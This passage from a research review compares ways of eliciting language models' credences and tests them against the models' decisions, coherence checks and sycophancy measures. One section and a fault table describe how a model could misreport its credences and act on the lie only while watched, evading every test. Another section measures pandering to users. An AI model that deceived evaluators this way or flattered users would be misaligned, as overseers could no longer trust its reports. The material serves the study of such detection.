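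Risk aversion explains these results poorly, because it should make a bettor stake less rather than switch sides. The market odds may matter more, since only the betting prompt included them. Averaging its own probability with the market's would not change which side a model bets on, but seeing the odds could lead it to reason differently and reach a new estimate, which the bet would then match. Asking for a probability after showing the odds would test this. The token-probability method also required a one-letter answer, while the betting prompt let the model reason first.

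Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models changed them. A model should keep its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. With confidence measured by token probabilities, the rank correlation between confidence and keeping an answer averaged 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on short factual questions, it was −0.89, so the model tended to change its answers more often when it was more confident in them.

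Calibration was a poor guide to consistency with behavior. Stated confidence and sampling consistency had similar expected calibration errors (0.13 and 0.12), but their average scores for consistency with behavior were 0.36 and 0.61. Pal and colleagues suggest judging elicitation methods on both measures.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, used penalties instead of bets. As in Ghosh and colleagues' choice between answering and passing, a right answer earned 1 point and abstaining earned nothing, but the loss for a wrong answer, λ points, varied. A model with confidence c should answer only if

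c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

When a wrong answer loses 10 points, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 0.91. Ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, stated about the same confidence whatever the penalty, which is reasonable because the penalty isn't evidence about the answer. But they also kept answering almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini's average stated confidence was 0.67, and only 26% of its decisions about whether to answer were consistent with its stated confidence. Telling models to base these decisions on their confidence made almost no difference.

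Scores improved for all ten models when Wang and colleagues applied the formula to each model's stated confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain, instead of leaving the decision to the model. They conclude that the models' confidence was often useful but that the models failed to use it. The improvement on this exam is weaker evidence than it seems, because all ten scores were still below zero, which is the score for abstaining from every question.

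The models may have a strong tendency to answer. Wang and colleagues also accept that the decisions might fit some internal probability better than they fit the stated one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about models' ability to act on internal confidence. One phase of that study instructed models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a given threshold, which is easier than working out the threshold from a penalty.

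In any test with set payoffs, attitudes to risk can look like inconsistency. Suppose a model states a probability of 60% and declines a bet that gains 2 points or loses 1. The bet has an expected gain of 0.8 points, but if the model weighs losing a point more than three times as heavily as gaining one, declining is the better choice. The refusal then reflects the model's preferences and need not contradict its stated credence.

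### Testing without knowing the preferences

Yamin and colleagues avoid this problem by making almost no assumptions about the model's preferences. Their tests use cases for which the researcher knows the truth, such as patients known to be ill or healthy. For each patient, the model states a probability p of illness in one conversation and chooses an action in another. The researcher then checks whether a near-rational chooser who believed the stated probabilities could have produced the same data.

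A near-rational chooser has a utility for each action if the patient is ill and another if the patient is healthy. It need not always take the best action. Instead, it selects the probabilities q_a of taking each action a, so as to maximise

(sum over actions of q_a × expected utility of a) − C(q)

C(q) is a penalty that either spreads choices across actions or ties them to a habit. With the first kind, better actions are more likely than worse ones, but the chooser doesn't always take the best one. With the second, the chooser is penalized for departing from a default policy, which could describe a model that habitually answers.

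The main restriction is that utilities depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill, not on the rest of the patient's description. Without this restriction, any behavior would count as rational, because a chooser's utilities could favor whichever action it took for each patient.

#### The independence test

Once the researcher knows the chooser's belief, its action should give no further information about the outcome:

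P(ill | p, action) = P(ill | p)

Suppose a model states a probability of 30% for 100 patients, then diagnoses 40 of them as ill and 60 as healthy (the figures are invented):

| Action | Patients | Actually ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses illness | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| Diagnoses no illness | 60 | 12 | 20% |

The model's decisions distinguish between patients to whom it gave the same probability. A near-rational chooser's probability of diagnosing a patient as ill depends on the patient only through its belief, so if it believed 30% in every case, chance alone would determine which of the 100 patients it diagnosed as ill. The model's decisions must therefore reflect some information that its reports left out.

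Independence is different from calibration. If half the patients in each row had been ill, the model would still pass the independence test, but its reports of 30% would be badly calibrated.

#### The monotonicity test

A model that chose its reports and actions at random would also pass the independence test. The second test therefore checks whether choices shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Let d_a be the utility of action a if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is healthy. For any two stated probabilities p < p′, a near-rational chooser satisfies

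sum of q_a(p) × d_a ≤ sum of q_a(p′) × d_a

Here q_a(p) is the share of cases with stated probability p in which the model takes action a. The inequality is strict if the shares differ.

The proof is short. At p, the chooser does at least as well with its own shares as it would with the shares it uses at p′, and vice versa. Adding these two inequalities cancels the penalties and leaves

(p′ − p) × sum of (q_a(p′) − q_a(p)) × d_a ≥ 0

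Since p′ − p is positive, the sum can't be negative.

The researcher doesn't know the values of d_a, so the test searches for values that fit. In this invented example, the model can also defer:

| Stated probability | Diagnoses illness | Defers | Diagnoses no illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Middle | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| High | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Deferring becomes more common and then less common, so checking each action separately would be misleading. Yamin and colleagues put the values of d_a on a scale from 0 to 1 and choose those that maximise the smallest step in the weighted sum between neighbouring rows. Here the best values are 0 for diagnosing no illness, 0.8 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing illness. They give weighted sums of 0.16, 0.50 and 0.84, so both steps are 0.34. A positive maximum is a strict pass, zero is a weak pass, and a negative maximum means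 that no utilities fit the choices.

#### Why these two tests are enough

Any near-rational chooser who holds the stated probabilities as beliefs must pass both tests, so a model that fails either one cannot be such a chooser, whatever its utilities. Yamin and colleagues also prove the converse, with a slightly looser condition on the penalty. If choices are monotone, some penalty and set of utilities make the observed shares optimal. If independence also holds, this chooser's actions have the same relationship to illness as the model's. The two would then produce identical data, so no further test on stated probabilities, actions and outcomes could tell them apart.

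Assuming no utilities makes the tests easier to pass. If a model diagnosed illness less often as its stated probability rose, it could pass the monotonicity test, because the search would find a decision-maker who prefers wrong diagnoses. A model that took the same action for every patient would pass the independence test and weakly pass the monotonicity test, whatever probabilities it stated.

### Results from four clinical tasks

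Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. They sampled 200 cases for each task and ran each case five times. The models were GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the independence test. To measure how large the failures were, Yamin and colleagues predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone, then from the stated probability and the action together. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the average squared error.

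| Model | Average reduction in error | 95% interval | Tasks with strict monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% | 2 of 4 |

The reduction was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations, including all four for heart disease. Yamin and colleagues describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models. But the percentage reduction can be small even when groups of patients differ noticeably. In the invented example with 100 patients, adding the action lowers the squared error by only 7%, from 0.210 to 0.195, although 45% of the patients in one group were ill and 20% in the other.

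The monotonicity results were better. Nine combinations passed strictly, six were consistent with a weak pass, and only Llama on the fever task clearly failed. No model passed strictly on diabetes, where GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had a monotonicity score of zero and adding its action did not improve the predictions. A model that hardly ever varied its action would produce this pattern.

Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't fix the independence failures, and the estimated dependence rose in 15 of the 16 combinations. This is unsurprising because recalibration gives every patient with a stated probability of 30% the same new number, so it can't distinguish between them. The technique that Yamin and colleagues used can also give neighbouring stated probabilities the same new number.

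#### Hidden knowledge or noise?

Yamin and colleagues interpret a failure of independence as a sign that the model has information that its report leaves out. Noise could also cause this failure. When they repeated a question, the standard deviation of the stated probabilities was about 0.10 on average. If a model's report and its action are two noisy readings of one credence, the two together will predict the outcome better than the report alone, so the model would fail the test even if its report left nothing out. Averaging the five reports for each case before testing would show how much of the failure is due to noise.

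Risk aversion does not explain these failures well. Yamin and colleagues prove that independence also holds for choosers who weigh losses more heavily than gains or distort probabilities, as in prospect theory, a leading psychological account of risky choice. The one requirement is that the patient affects the chooser's evaluation of each action only through the chooser's belief.

They also checked whether reports depended on the stakes, by telling the models that squared error would determine their score. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, this changed the reports about as much as repeating the question did. Llama's reports changed by 0.22 (root mean square), compared with a standard deviation of 0.10 across repeats.

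#### The iterated-expectation test

Another test checked coherence without using decisions. Like Potash's, it relied on the law of total probability, comparing the probability of illness a model gave directly with one calculated from its answers about a further detail of the patient. The models were usually much less coherent than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities. No model was consistently the most coherent, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. The results can differ because a decision-maker can act faithfully on incoherent probabilities.

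### One number behind sixteen outputs

Yamin and colleagues' tests treat the stated probability as the belief and look for contradictions. Smolin and Wilder treat it as one imperfect measurement of a hidden number z, alongside 15 others. Their 16 outputs for each case consisted of three reports of probability and 13 decisions. One decision came without payoffs, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease. The other 12 came in matched sets of three. For example, a model that wants the highest expected score should give the same answer to all of these:

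- whether to screen, if the instruction is to screen whenever the probability of disease is at least 20%;
- whether to accept a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise;
- whether to screen, if missing a case costs four times as much as screening a healthy patient.

For each decision, the statistical model assumes that

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

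with β above zero, so that a higher z always makes action more likely. Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three reports and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable of the nine models, z explained about 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs it had to predict.

In a harder test, they fitted the statistical model on two of the three ways of presenting a decision and predicted choices in the third. They also fitted it on two subject areas and predicted choices in another. Predictions for the most capable models remained very accurate, with AUROCs close to 1, which would be unlikely if those models' choices came from unrelated habits, one for each prompt. Predictions for weaker models became much less accurate.

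In the best models, one stated probability has over 90% of z's predictive power, measured as performance above chance. For example, if z inferred from all the other outputs ranked 92% of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone ranked 88% correctly, the ratio would be 0.38/0.42, or about 90%, since chance is 50%. For these models, asking once for a probability is nearly as informative as asking 15 different questions.

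#### Framing effects

The fitted equation also gives the value of z at which a model is as likely to act as not. If the model follows its instructions, this threshold should match the one in the prompt. Among three models Smolin and Wilder show as examples, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest. The thresholds of Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off and depended on how the prompt presented the decision. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action in another framing. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could make this rational.

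Even in the weaker models, choices in all three framings rose with z. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but don't hold them directly as probabilities. If so, comparing a model's stated probabilities would show which case it finds more likely, but a stated "30%" would not determine the odds at which it should bet.

The thresholds also provide evidence about the reporting function g, which fitting z alone cannot do. If a model always reports half its credence and is told to screen at 20%, it will start screening when its credence reaches 20%, which it reports as 10%. Its fitted threshold will then be about 10%. Thresholds close to the instructed ones are therefore evidence against this kind of distortion in GPT-5.6 Terra, assuming the model compares the instruction with its actual credence and not with the number it would report.

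Smolin and Wilder also ran the independence test with z in place of the stated probability. For highly capable models, the average violation was below 5% of the rate at which the outcome occurred. Because z combines many outputs, this fits the idea that noise in single reports causes part of the failure in the clinical tasks. But they inferred z partly from the decision under test, which probably made the test easier to pass.

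#### Which conversation holds the belief?

About half of the variation in a model's stated probabilities for a single case came from the reasoning before them, so Smolin and Wilder also tested whether reports and decisions agree more when they follow the same reasoning. In Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, probability reports and decisions generally predicted each other better after the same reasoning than after different reasoning.

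If a researcher asks for a probability and a decision in separate conversations, the model may reason its way to 40% in one and 60% in the other. Its report and its action can then disagree even though each fits the reasoning before it. If the researcher asks for both in one conversation, they can agree just because the model read its earlier number and chose an action to match. Smolin and Wilder's branching design avoids both problems. The model reasons once, without committing to a number, and the researcher then continues from copies of that text, asking for a probability in one copy and a decision in another.

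Reasoning may also affect how closely actions follow beliefs. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about where it was and whether it had the key, and a statistical model to infer from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the expected value that gpt-oss-20b loses by not taking the best action given those beliefs.

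Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The decoded beliefs became less precise after reasoning, so better information about the model's position can't explain the smaller gap. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still tried to walk into it.

These figures depend on the inferred values, which predicted behavior poorly. With four possible moves, they predicted only 29% of new actions before reasoning and 45% after it. Some of the apparent gap between belief and action may therefore come from errors in the inferred values.

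### Deceivers and other limits

Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its credences and still pass both of their tests, but in some cases a simple deception is enough.

Suppose a model diagnoses illness whenever its credence reaches 0.4, but always reports half its credence. Patients with the same reported credence also have the same true credence assigned to them, so the independence test detects nothing. Diagnoses become more common as the reported credence rises, so the model passes the monotonicity test too. The researcher sees a model that diagnoses illness at a credence of 0.2, as an honest model would if it considered a missed illness four times as bad as a false alarm. The true threshold of 0.4 implies a ratio of only 1.5. Without knowing the model's utilities, the researcher can't tell whether it is underreporting its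 credences or is honest and more averse to missing an illness.

A model that lies selectively is easier to catch. Suppose it reports a 20% chance of illness both for patients it thinks have a 20% chance and for some it thinks have a 60% chance, but diagnoses illness only in the second group. It fails the independence test because its diagnoses depend on information missing from its reports. To pass, it would have to ignore what it knows and treat both groups alike, at least during the test. The test therefore discourages selective lying in a model that wants to act on its real beliefs, but not in one that is willing to make worse decisions while researchers are watching.

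Passing both tests can be misleading even without deception. Kumaran, who linked stated confidence to a model's readiness to stand by its answers, also tested that link by intervening on Gemma 4's activations. Shifting them along a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often the model later withdrew its answers. Suppose a model's reports and decisions both depend on the same combination of its credence and a general readiness to commit. The model would pass both tests, because its action adds no information once the researcher knows the report, and its choices shift steadily as the report rises. An interpretationist might call the combination a belief. But a researcher who wants to know how strong the model considers its evidence would be measuring the wrong thing. The report and decisions would agree partly because both reflect the readiness to commit, just as two methods can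 agree because they share a bias.

The results also apply only to the kinds of decision that researchers have sampled. Adding Llama's action reduced the prediction error by about 30% on diabetes but only 5% on fever, so the reduction can vary greatly even between diseases. Smolin and Wilder covered three quite different subjects, but always with a single yes-or-no question and an immediate choice, so they did not establish whether beliefs inferred this way would also predict what a model does in other kinds of task.

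## Combining the checks in one benchmark

A researcher who runs several tests on one elicitation method may get conflicting results. If the tests usually ranked methods in the same order, researchers could run an easy test instead of the others.

Xia and colleagues checked this with the results for their ten methods and 11 models. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of results that two statistics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.64 means the statistics agree on 82% of pairs, and a tau of 0.26 means they agree on 63%.

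| Pair of statistics | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Brier score and ECE | 0.64 |
| Prompt robustness and stability | 0.50 |
| Sensitivity and AUROC | 0.26 |
| Prompt robustness and AUROC | −0.33 |
| Prompt robustness and sensitivity | −0.47 |
| Stability and sensitivity | −0.80 |

The negative figures matter most for benchmark design. A method whose scores hardly change for any reason does well on robustness and stability but badly on sensitivity, so choosing methods for their stability mostly selects insensitive ones. Real methods rarely avoid this trade-off, but it is avoidable in principle, since the oracle in Xia and colleagues' simulation was perfectly stable and perfectly sensitive.

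Methods with a lower calibration error (ECE) also had a slight tendency to be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures. An extreme case was a score computed from the model's attention heads, the parts that relate tokens to one another. Its ECE was an excellent 0.02 to 0.05 on all four sets of questions, but its AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.61.

No method was best on every statistic. If ranks are averaged across tests, good results on easy tests can make up for complete failure on an essential one. P(I know) came first overall this way, even though it doesn't depend on the answer. Setting a separate pass mark for each test avoids this.

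### Does coherence predict accuracy?

Calibration tests need known answers, which may take years to arrive for long-range forecasts. If coherent forecasters also tend to be accurate, coherence checks could help identify accurate forecasters sooner, since they don't require those answers.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested this with forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions concerned events in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. Some came from forecasting sites, and a language model wrote the others from news articles. The researchers combined the questions into logically related sets, asked the forecasters each question separately, and applied ten consistency checks to the answers.

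They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives p to an event and q to its negation, the violation is

violation = −2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 0.5 for a statement and 0.6 for its negation give a violation of 0.010, and forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 give 0.057, although both pairs miss a sum of 1 by 0.1. The second violation is larger because the coherent probability for the negation would have been 0.11, which is 11 times the forecast of 0.01.

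The table shows how strongly forecasters' average violations correlated with their Brier scores. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that more coherent forecasters were more accurate.

| Check | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "A and B" lies within its logical limits | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
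| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A or B" lies within its logical limits | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second measure of violation, based on statistical noise instead of profit, gave 0.85 and 0.66 for all ten checks together. The check on conditional probabilities was the most informative in this table. Negation and paraphrase, the easiest checks to run, predicted accuracy on one set of questions but not the other.

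Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that better models may be better at everything. General ability doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because error rates on a broad test of knowledge correlated less strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. But these correlations compare forecasters with one another, so a user can't rely on them to decide which of one model's forecasts to trust. Potash's later results on seven newer models are relevant to that decision, because larger gaps between direct and calculated answers went with larger errors on individual questions.

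Paleka and colleagues also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more coherent. They had GPT-4o mini forecast related questions, then adjusted the answers to remove the trader's profit. This improved coherence on the checks used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably improve accuracy, or coherence on other checks. So even if coherence indicates accuracy in unadjusted forecasters, it can stop doing so once a forecaster has been adjusted for coherence. A researcher who develops a method using negation pairs should keep other checks, such as conditional probabilities, for the final test.

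### Paid and unpaid reports from people

Economists have made similar comparisons with people. In *Belief elicitation*, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015) elicited beliefs from participants in a simple two-player game. They compared simply asking participants for their beliefs with five "truth serums", methods that pay participants in ways meant to make answering honestly their best option. They judged each method by whether a person's probabilities added up correctly and how well those probabilities predicted that person's own behaviour and the behaviour of other players.

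Beliefs from the paid methods predicted people's own behaviour better than beliefs from simply asking, but simply asking did equally well on the other two criteria. According to the working-paper version of *Belief elicitation*, the five truth serums did not differ from one another.

The reason for the difference isn't obvious. Unpaid participants may give careless answers, which would weaken the link with their behaviour, but carelessness should also have made their beliefs less accurate. Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) warn in *Experimental methods* that people who aren't paid for honesty may adjust their stated beliefs to justify what they did, but that would have strengthened the link.

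A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that paying people was a waste of money, but the results on behaviour alone would suggest that it was worthwhile. Charness and colleagues note that an experimenter may want either the most accurate report of the truth or the belief that influenced a person's choice, and the best method for one may not be the best for the other.

Their review also gives a human baseline for how often choices match stated beliefs. In several of the experiments they cite, people chose the best action given their own stated beliefs only 60% to 80% of the time. Most people would fail a benchmark that required a language model to do so 95% of the time.

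*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared three methods using beliefs that the experimenters had induced, so they knew what accurate reports would be. The binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a prize, produced larger errors than simply asking. The other paid method used a random draw to decide whether the participant would bet on the event or on a lottery with known odds. It also reduced accuracy, but by less. Both paid methods took participants more time and effort than simply asking. Paid methods may predict behaviour better and still be less accurate when the right credence is known, which is a reason to test methods against both behaviour and known credences.

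### A full validation: the Pander Score

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, validated a method that reads credences from ordinary text. They wanted to measure how far the credence a model expresses follows the belief its user seems to hold, which is a form of sycophancy.

Botas and colleagues compiled 349 propositions and had two language models write roughly 32 user messages for each, ranging from sceptical to credulous. Eighteen models replied to these messages in ordinary prose. Two judge models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, then estimated the credence expressed in each message and each reply. A reply's score is the judge's estimate of what a sincere person who gave exactly that reply would consider a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true. The researchers averaged the two judges' estimates and excluded cases where the estimates differed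 by more than 0.2.

For each proposition, they fitted the line

log-odds of the reply's credence = α + β × log-odds of the user's credence

The Pander Score is 100 times the average β. If a model has a score of 20 and the user's apparent credence rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the credence expressed in the model's reply rises from 0.5 to about 0.57. In conversation, the current flagship models' scores ranged from 1 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2.

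These were the main checks on the credence readings:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Credence falls in the intended range (100 propositions, each run twice) | 193 of 200 runs, or 96.5% |
| Credences in a proposition and its negation sum to 1 (40 pairs) | Average error of 0.029 |
| Stronger claims never get higher credences than weaker ones (20 triples) | 20 of 20 |
| Repeating the whole procedure with new messages (100 propositions) | Rank correlation of 0.993 |
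| Agreement between the two judges | Correlation of 0.91 |
| Agreement with the median human rating (147 replies) | Correlation of 0.77 |

For the range check, the propositions ran from "The Sun orbits the Earth" to "The Earth orbits the Sun", with claims in between such as that the number of stars in the observable universe is odd. The target ranges were narrow for certain and evenly balanced claims, but "likely false" covered 0.05 to 0.45 and "likely true" covered 0.55 to 0.95. A crude judge that sorted replies into five categories and returned 0.02, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 0.98 could pass this check. It could also pass the negation and entailment checks, because the entailment check allows ties. Yet it would miss a shift from 0.50 to 0.57, the kind of shift the Pander Score has to measure. Nothing suggests that the real judges are this crude, but these three checks would not reveal it if they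 were.

In the negation and entailment checks, the judges scored the same replies against different propositions, such as the triple that US growth in 2027 would exceed 1%, 3% or 5%. An error would therefore come from the judges, not the model. The figures in the table are also based on medians over many replies. Among individual replies, the negation error exceeded 0.1 in 8.2% of cases, and the triples were in the right order in 95.1%.

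The correlation of 0.993 between repeated runs would be lower on harder material. The propositions ranged from certainly false to certainly true, and a wide spread between items makes any method look more reliable. A set of only contested claims would be a stricter test.

Two language models could agree because they share a bias, so the human ratings are more independent evidence, but they were noisy. Fewer than half of the annotations came from people who passed both attention checks, and Botas and colleagues excluded the rest. Among the remaining annotators, one person's ratings correlated at 0.51 with the consensus of the others, while the judges' scores correlated at 0.72. Some of the gap between 0.77 and perfect agreement is therefore probably noise in the human ratings. But the judges' scores differed from the median human rating by 0.155 on average, which is a lot for anyone who needs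 the credence in a single reply.

Botas and colleagues also included a sensitivity test. For each of 50 propositions that are politically sensitive in China, they predicted whether two Chinese models would have higher or lower credences than two Western models. They were right on 38.

The most useful result for other researchers is that, in conversation, changing which model wrote the user messages shifted Pander Scores but hardly changed the order of the models. Every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on messages by GPT-5.4-mini than on those by Gemini 3 Flash, which is a large shift when only 27 points separate the highest and lowest flagship models. No statistically clear difference between two models reversed. GLM-5.2 therefore panders more than Claude Fable 5 whichever model writes the messages, but GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7 depends on the writer.

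All this supports the method as a measure of the credences models express. It does not show that the models hold those credences. Botas and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they instruct the judge to ignore any "true internal state". The distinction matters for interpreting the rise in Claude Fable 5's score from 1 to 19 when the user's message assigned a task instead of asking a question. The model's beliefs may have become more responsive to the user, or it may have gone along with assumptions it did not share, and we can't tell which from the judges' readings. If a model wrote the opposite of what it believed, the judges could still read its replies coherently and agree with human readers. Only the range check would expose this, and only on claims where the researchers already knew what the model should believe.

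### Which faults each test catches

The table shows how five faulty methods would do on six tests, assuming each fault occurs in pure form. "Choices" means Yamin and colleagues' independence and monotonicity tests, and "known credences" means stated chances and planted beliefs.

| Faulty method | Rewording | Changed answer | Calibration | Agreement | Choices | Known credences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
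| Constant reporter | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Probe that reads truth | Pass | Pass | Pass | Mostly pass | Pass | Fail |
| Imitator of calibrated speech | Pass | Fail | Pass | Partly pass | Fail | Fail |
| Two methods with a shared bias | Pass | Pass | Depends | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Consistent deceiver | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The constant reporter passes the calibration check by always returning the model's overall accuracy. Its scores never vary, so they can't correlate with another method's. It also fails the independence test whenever the model's choices contain any information about the truth.

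A probe that tracks the truth instead of the model's beliefs is harder to detect. Suppose it returns 1 for every true claim and 0 for every false one. Given the probe's output, the model's choices add no information about the truth, so the probe passes the independence test. If the model acts more often on true claims than on false ones, the probe also passes the monotonicity test. It agrees with an accurate method wherever the model is right. Only claims that the model gets wrong can reveal the problem, and planting false beliefs in the model provides such claims.

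The imitator gives each question the usual accuracy for its type, such as 60% for obscure dates. It gives two rival answers to the same question the same score, and planting a belief in the model doesn't change that score. Other methods partly agree with the imitator because they also give lower scores to harder questions. The model's choices can reveal the imitator if they depend on what the model knows about each question.

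The two methods with a shared bias both add a bonus to the model's credence when the topic is familiar. The bonus looks like overconfidence on a calibration test, unless the model is underconfident about familiar topics or the researcher recalibrates each topic separately. Problems with known chances reveal the bonus if they include both familiar and unfamiliar settings. The model's choices reveal it if they do not have the same bias. Among claims with equal scores, the model will then act more readily on the unfamiliar ones, because its credence in them is higher.

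The deceiver reports its real credence whenever it expects the researcher to know the answer. On other claims it lies, and it acts in line with the lie while anyone is watching. It passes every test because the tests with known answers use only claims it is honest about. A probe's output might contradict the deceiver's statements, but Cooney's results suggest that this check is unreliable.

### A protocol, with an invented example

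The procedure below combines these tests, using an invented "ticket method" and illustrative figures. The evaluator asks a model how many cents it would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true. An answer of 70 cents gives a score of 0.70.

The first step is to write down what the method is meant to measure. For the ticket method, the target is the model's credence in a yes-or-no claim when it answers without reasoning first. If the target were instead the chance that the claim is true, the same results could lead to a different verdict.

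Next, choose items for which different faults would give different results. The researcher in the example uses:

- 200 matched pairs of claims, one true and one false, such as "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" and "Coppola directed *Fight Club*";
- 90 problems with known chances, ten for each chance from 10% to 90%, which describe the contents of an urn in varied ways;
- 20 false claims planted by training a copy of the model.

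The researcher should set the pass marks before collecting any data, based on how much error the intended use can tolerate. The plan should also specify what happens after a failure. In this benchmark, the researcher may correct the scores once, using half of the urn problems, and must test the correction on the other half.

| Test | Pass mark | Raw price | Corrected price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one wording | At least 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
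| Effect of relevant evidence divided by effect of an irrelevant sentence | At least 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Average error on known chances | At most 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Average score for planted claims | At least 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Resolution on known answers | At least 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Lower of the correlations with two other methods | At least 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Prediction error removed by adding the model's choice | At most 5% | 2% | 2% |

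The researcher asks about each claim in four ways, varying the phrasing, the order of the information and the format of the price (cents, or a fraction of a dollar). Scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 between claims and 0.07 between wordings, so the reliability of one wording is 0.040/0.045, or 0.89. The researcher also checks that scores change when they should. Adding a passage that supports the claim raises the average score by 0.21, while adding an irrelevant sentence changes it by only 0.03.

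**Known chances.** The raw method fails here. When the chance is 20% the model offers 32 cents, and when it is 80% the model offers 68 cents. Its prices are only 60% as far from the middle of the scale as they should be. The correction reverses this:

corrected score = 0.5 + (raw score − 0.5) / 0.6

On the urn problems held back for testing, the corrected scores are off by an average of 0.03. The researcher uses the planted claims to test whether the correction also works outside urn problems. The researcher first confirms from practical tasks, such as writing code, that the trained copy relies on the false claims. The corrected scores for these claims average 0.88 in the trained copy, compared with 0.13 in an untouched copy.

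Checked against the known answers for the matched pairs, the raw prices are perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.210. The correction moves every price away from 0.5, which adds a calibration error of 0.018 and raises the Brier score to 0.228. A researcher who relied on calibration would therefore reject the correction. But the urn problems suggest that the model is overconfident about these claims and hides this by setting prices closer to 0.5 than its credences. A hospital that wants the probability that each claim is true should use the raw price, while a researcher who wants the model's credence should use the corrected one. When the target is credence, the pass mark therefore applies to resolution, not calibration.

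**Other methods.** The researcher compares the ticket price with the token probability of "True" and with a probe trained on the urn chances. The price correlates at 0.72 with the token probability and 0.54 with the probe, and those two correlate at 0.48. If the methods' errors are independent, the price correlates at 0.9 with the factor common to all three methods, the token probability at 0.8 and the probe at 0.6. A shared bias towards familiar topics can't explain much of this agreement, because the two claims in each pair are about equally familiar.

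**Choices.** In separate conversations, the model accepts or declines bets on the same claims. Adding these choices to the score barely improves predictions of which claims are true, and acceptance rises steadily with the score. The odds at which the model starts to accept also help to test the correction:

| Bet | Should accept above | Raw price at which it starts to accept | Corrected price |
|---|---|---|---|
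| Gain 4 points or lose 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Gain 1 point or lose 4 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

If the raw price were the credence, risk aversion could explain why the model does not accept the first bet until 0.34, but not why it accepts the other at 0.66, where the expected loss is 0.70 points. Prices that are too close to the middle of the scale explain both results.

**Uncertainty.** For a typical claim, averaging four wordings leaves a standard error of 0.035, and the correction raises this to 0.058. The 95% interval is therefore about ±0.11, which accounts only for the effect of wording. The researcher calculates an interval for each claim from its own four scores, and 36 of the 400 claims have intervals wider than ±0.25. For the averages in the results table, the researcher resamples whole pairs of claims, much as Botas and colleagues resampled propositions, because scores for the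 same claim are not independent.

The raw ticket method fails, and the corrected method passes. The researcher can use the corrected method to estimate this model's credences in short factual claims to within about 0.1, except for the 36 unstable claims. The researcher should not report a single number for those. A new model would need its own correction. Claims about the model's own plans would need separate evidence, because none of the items tested whether the model reports honestly when it has a reason to lie.
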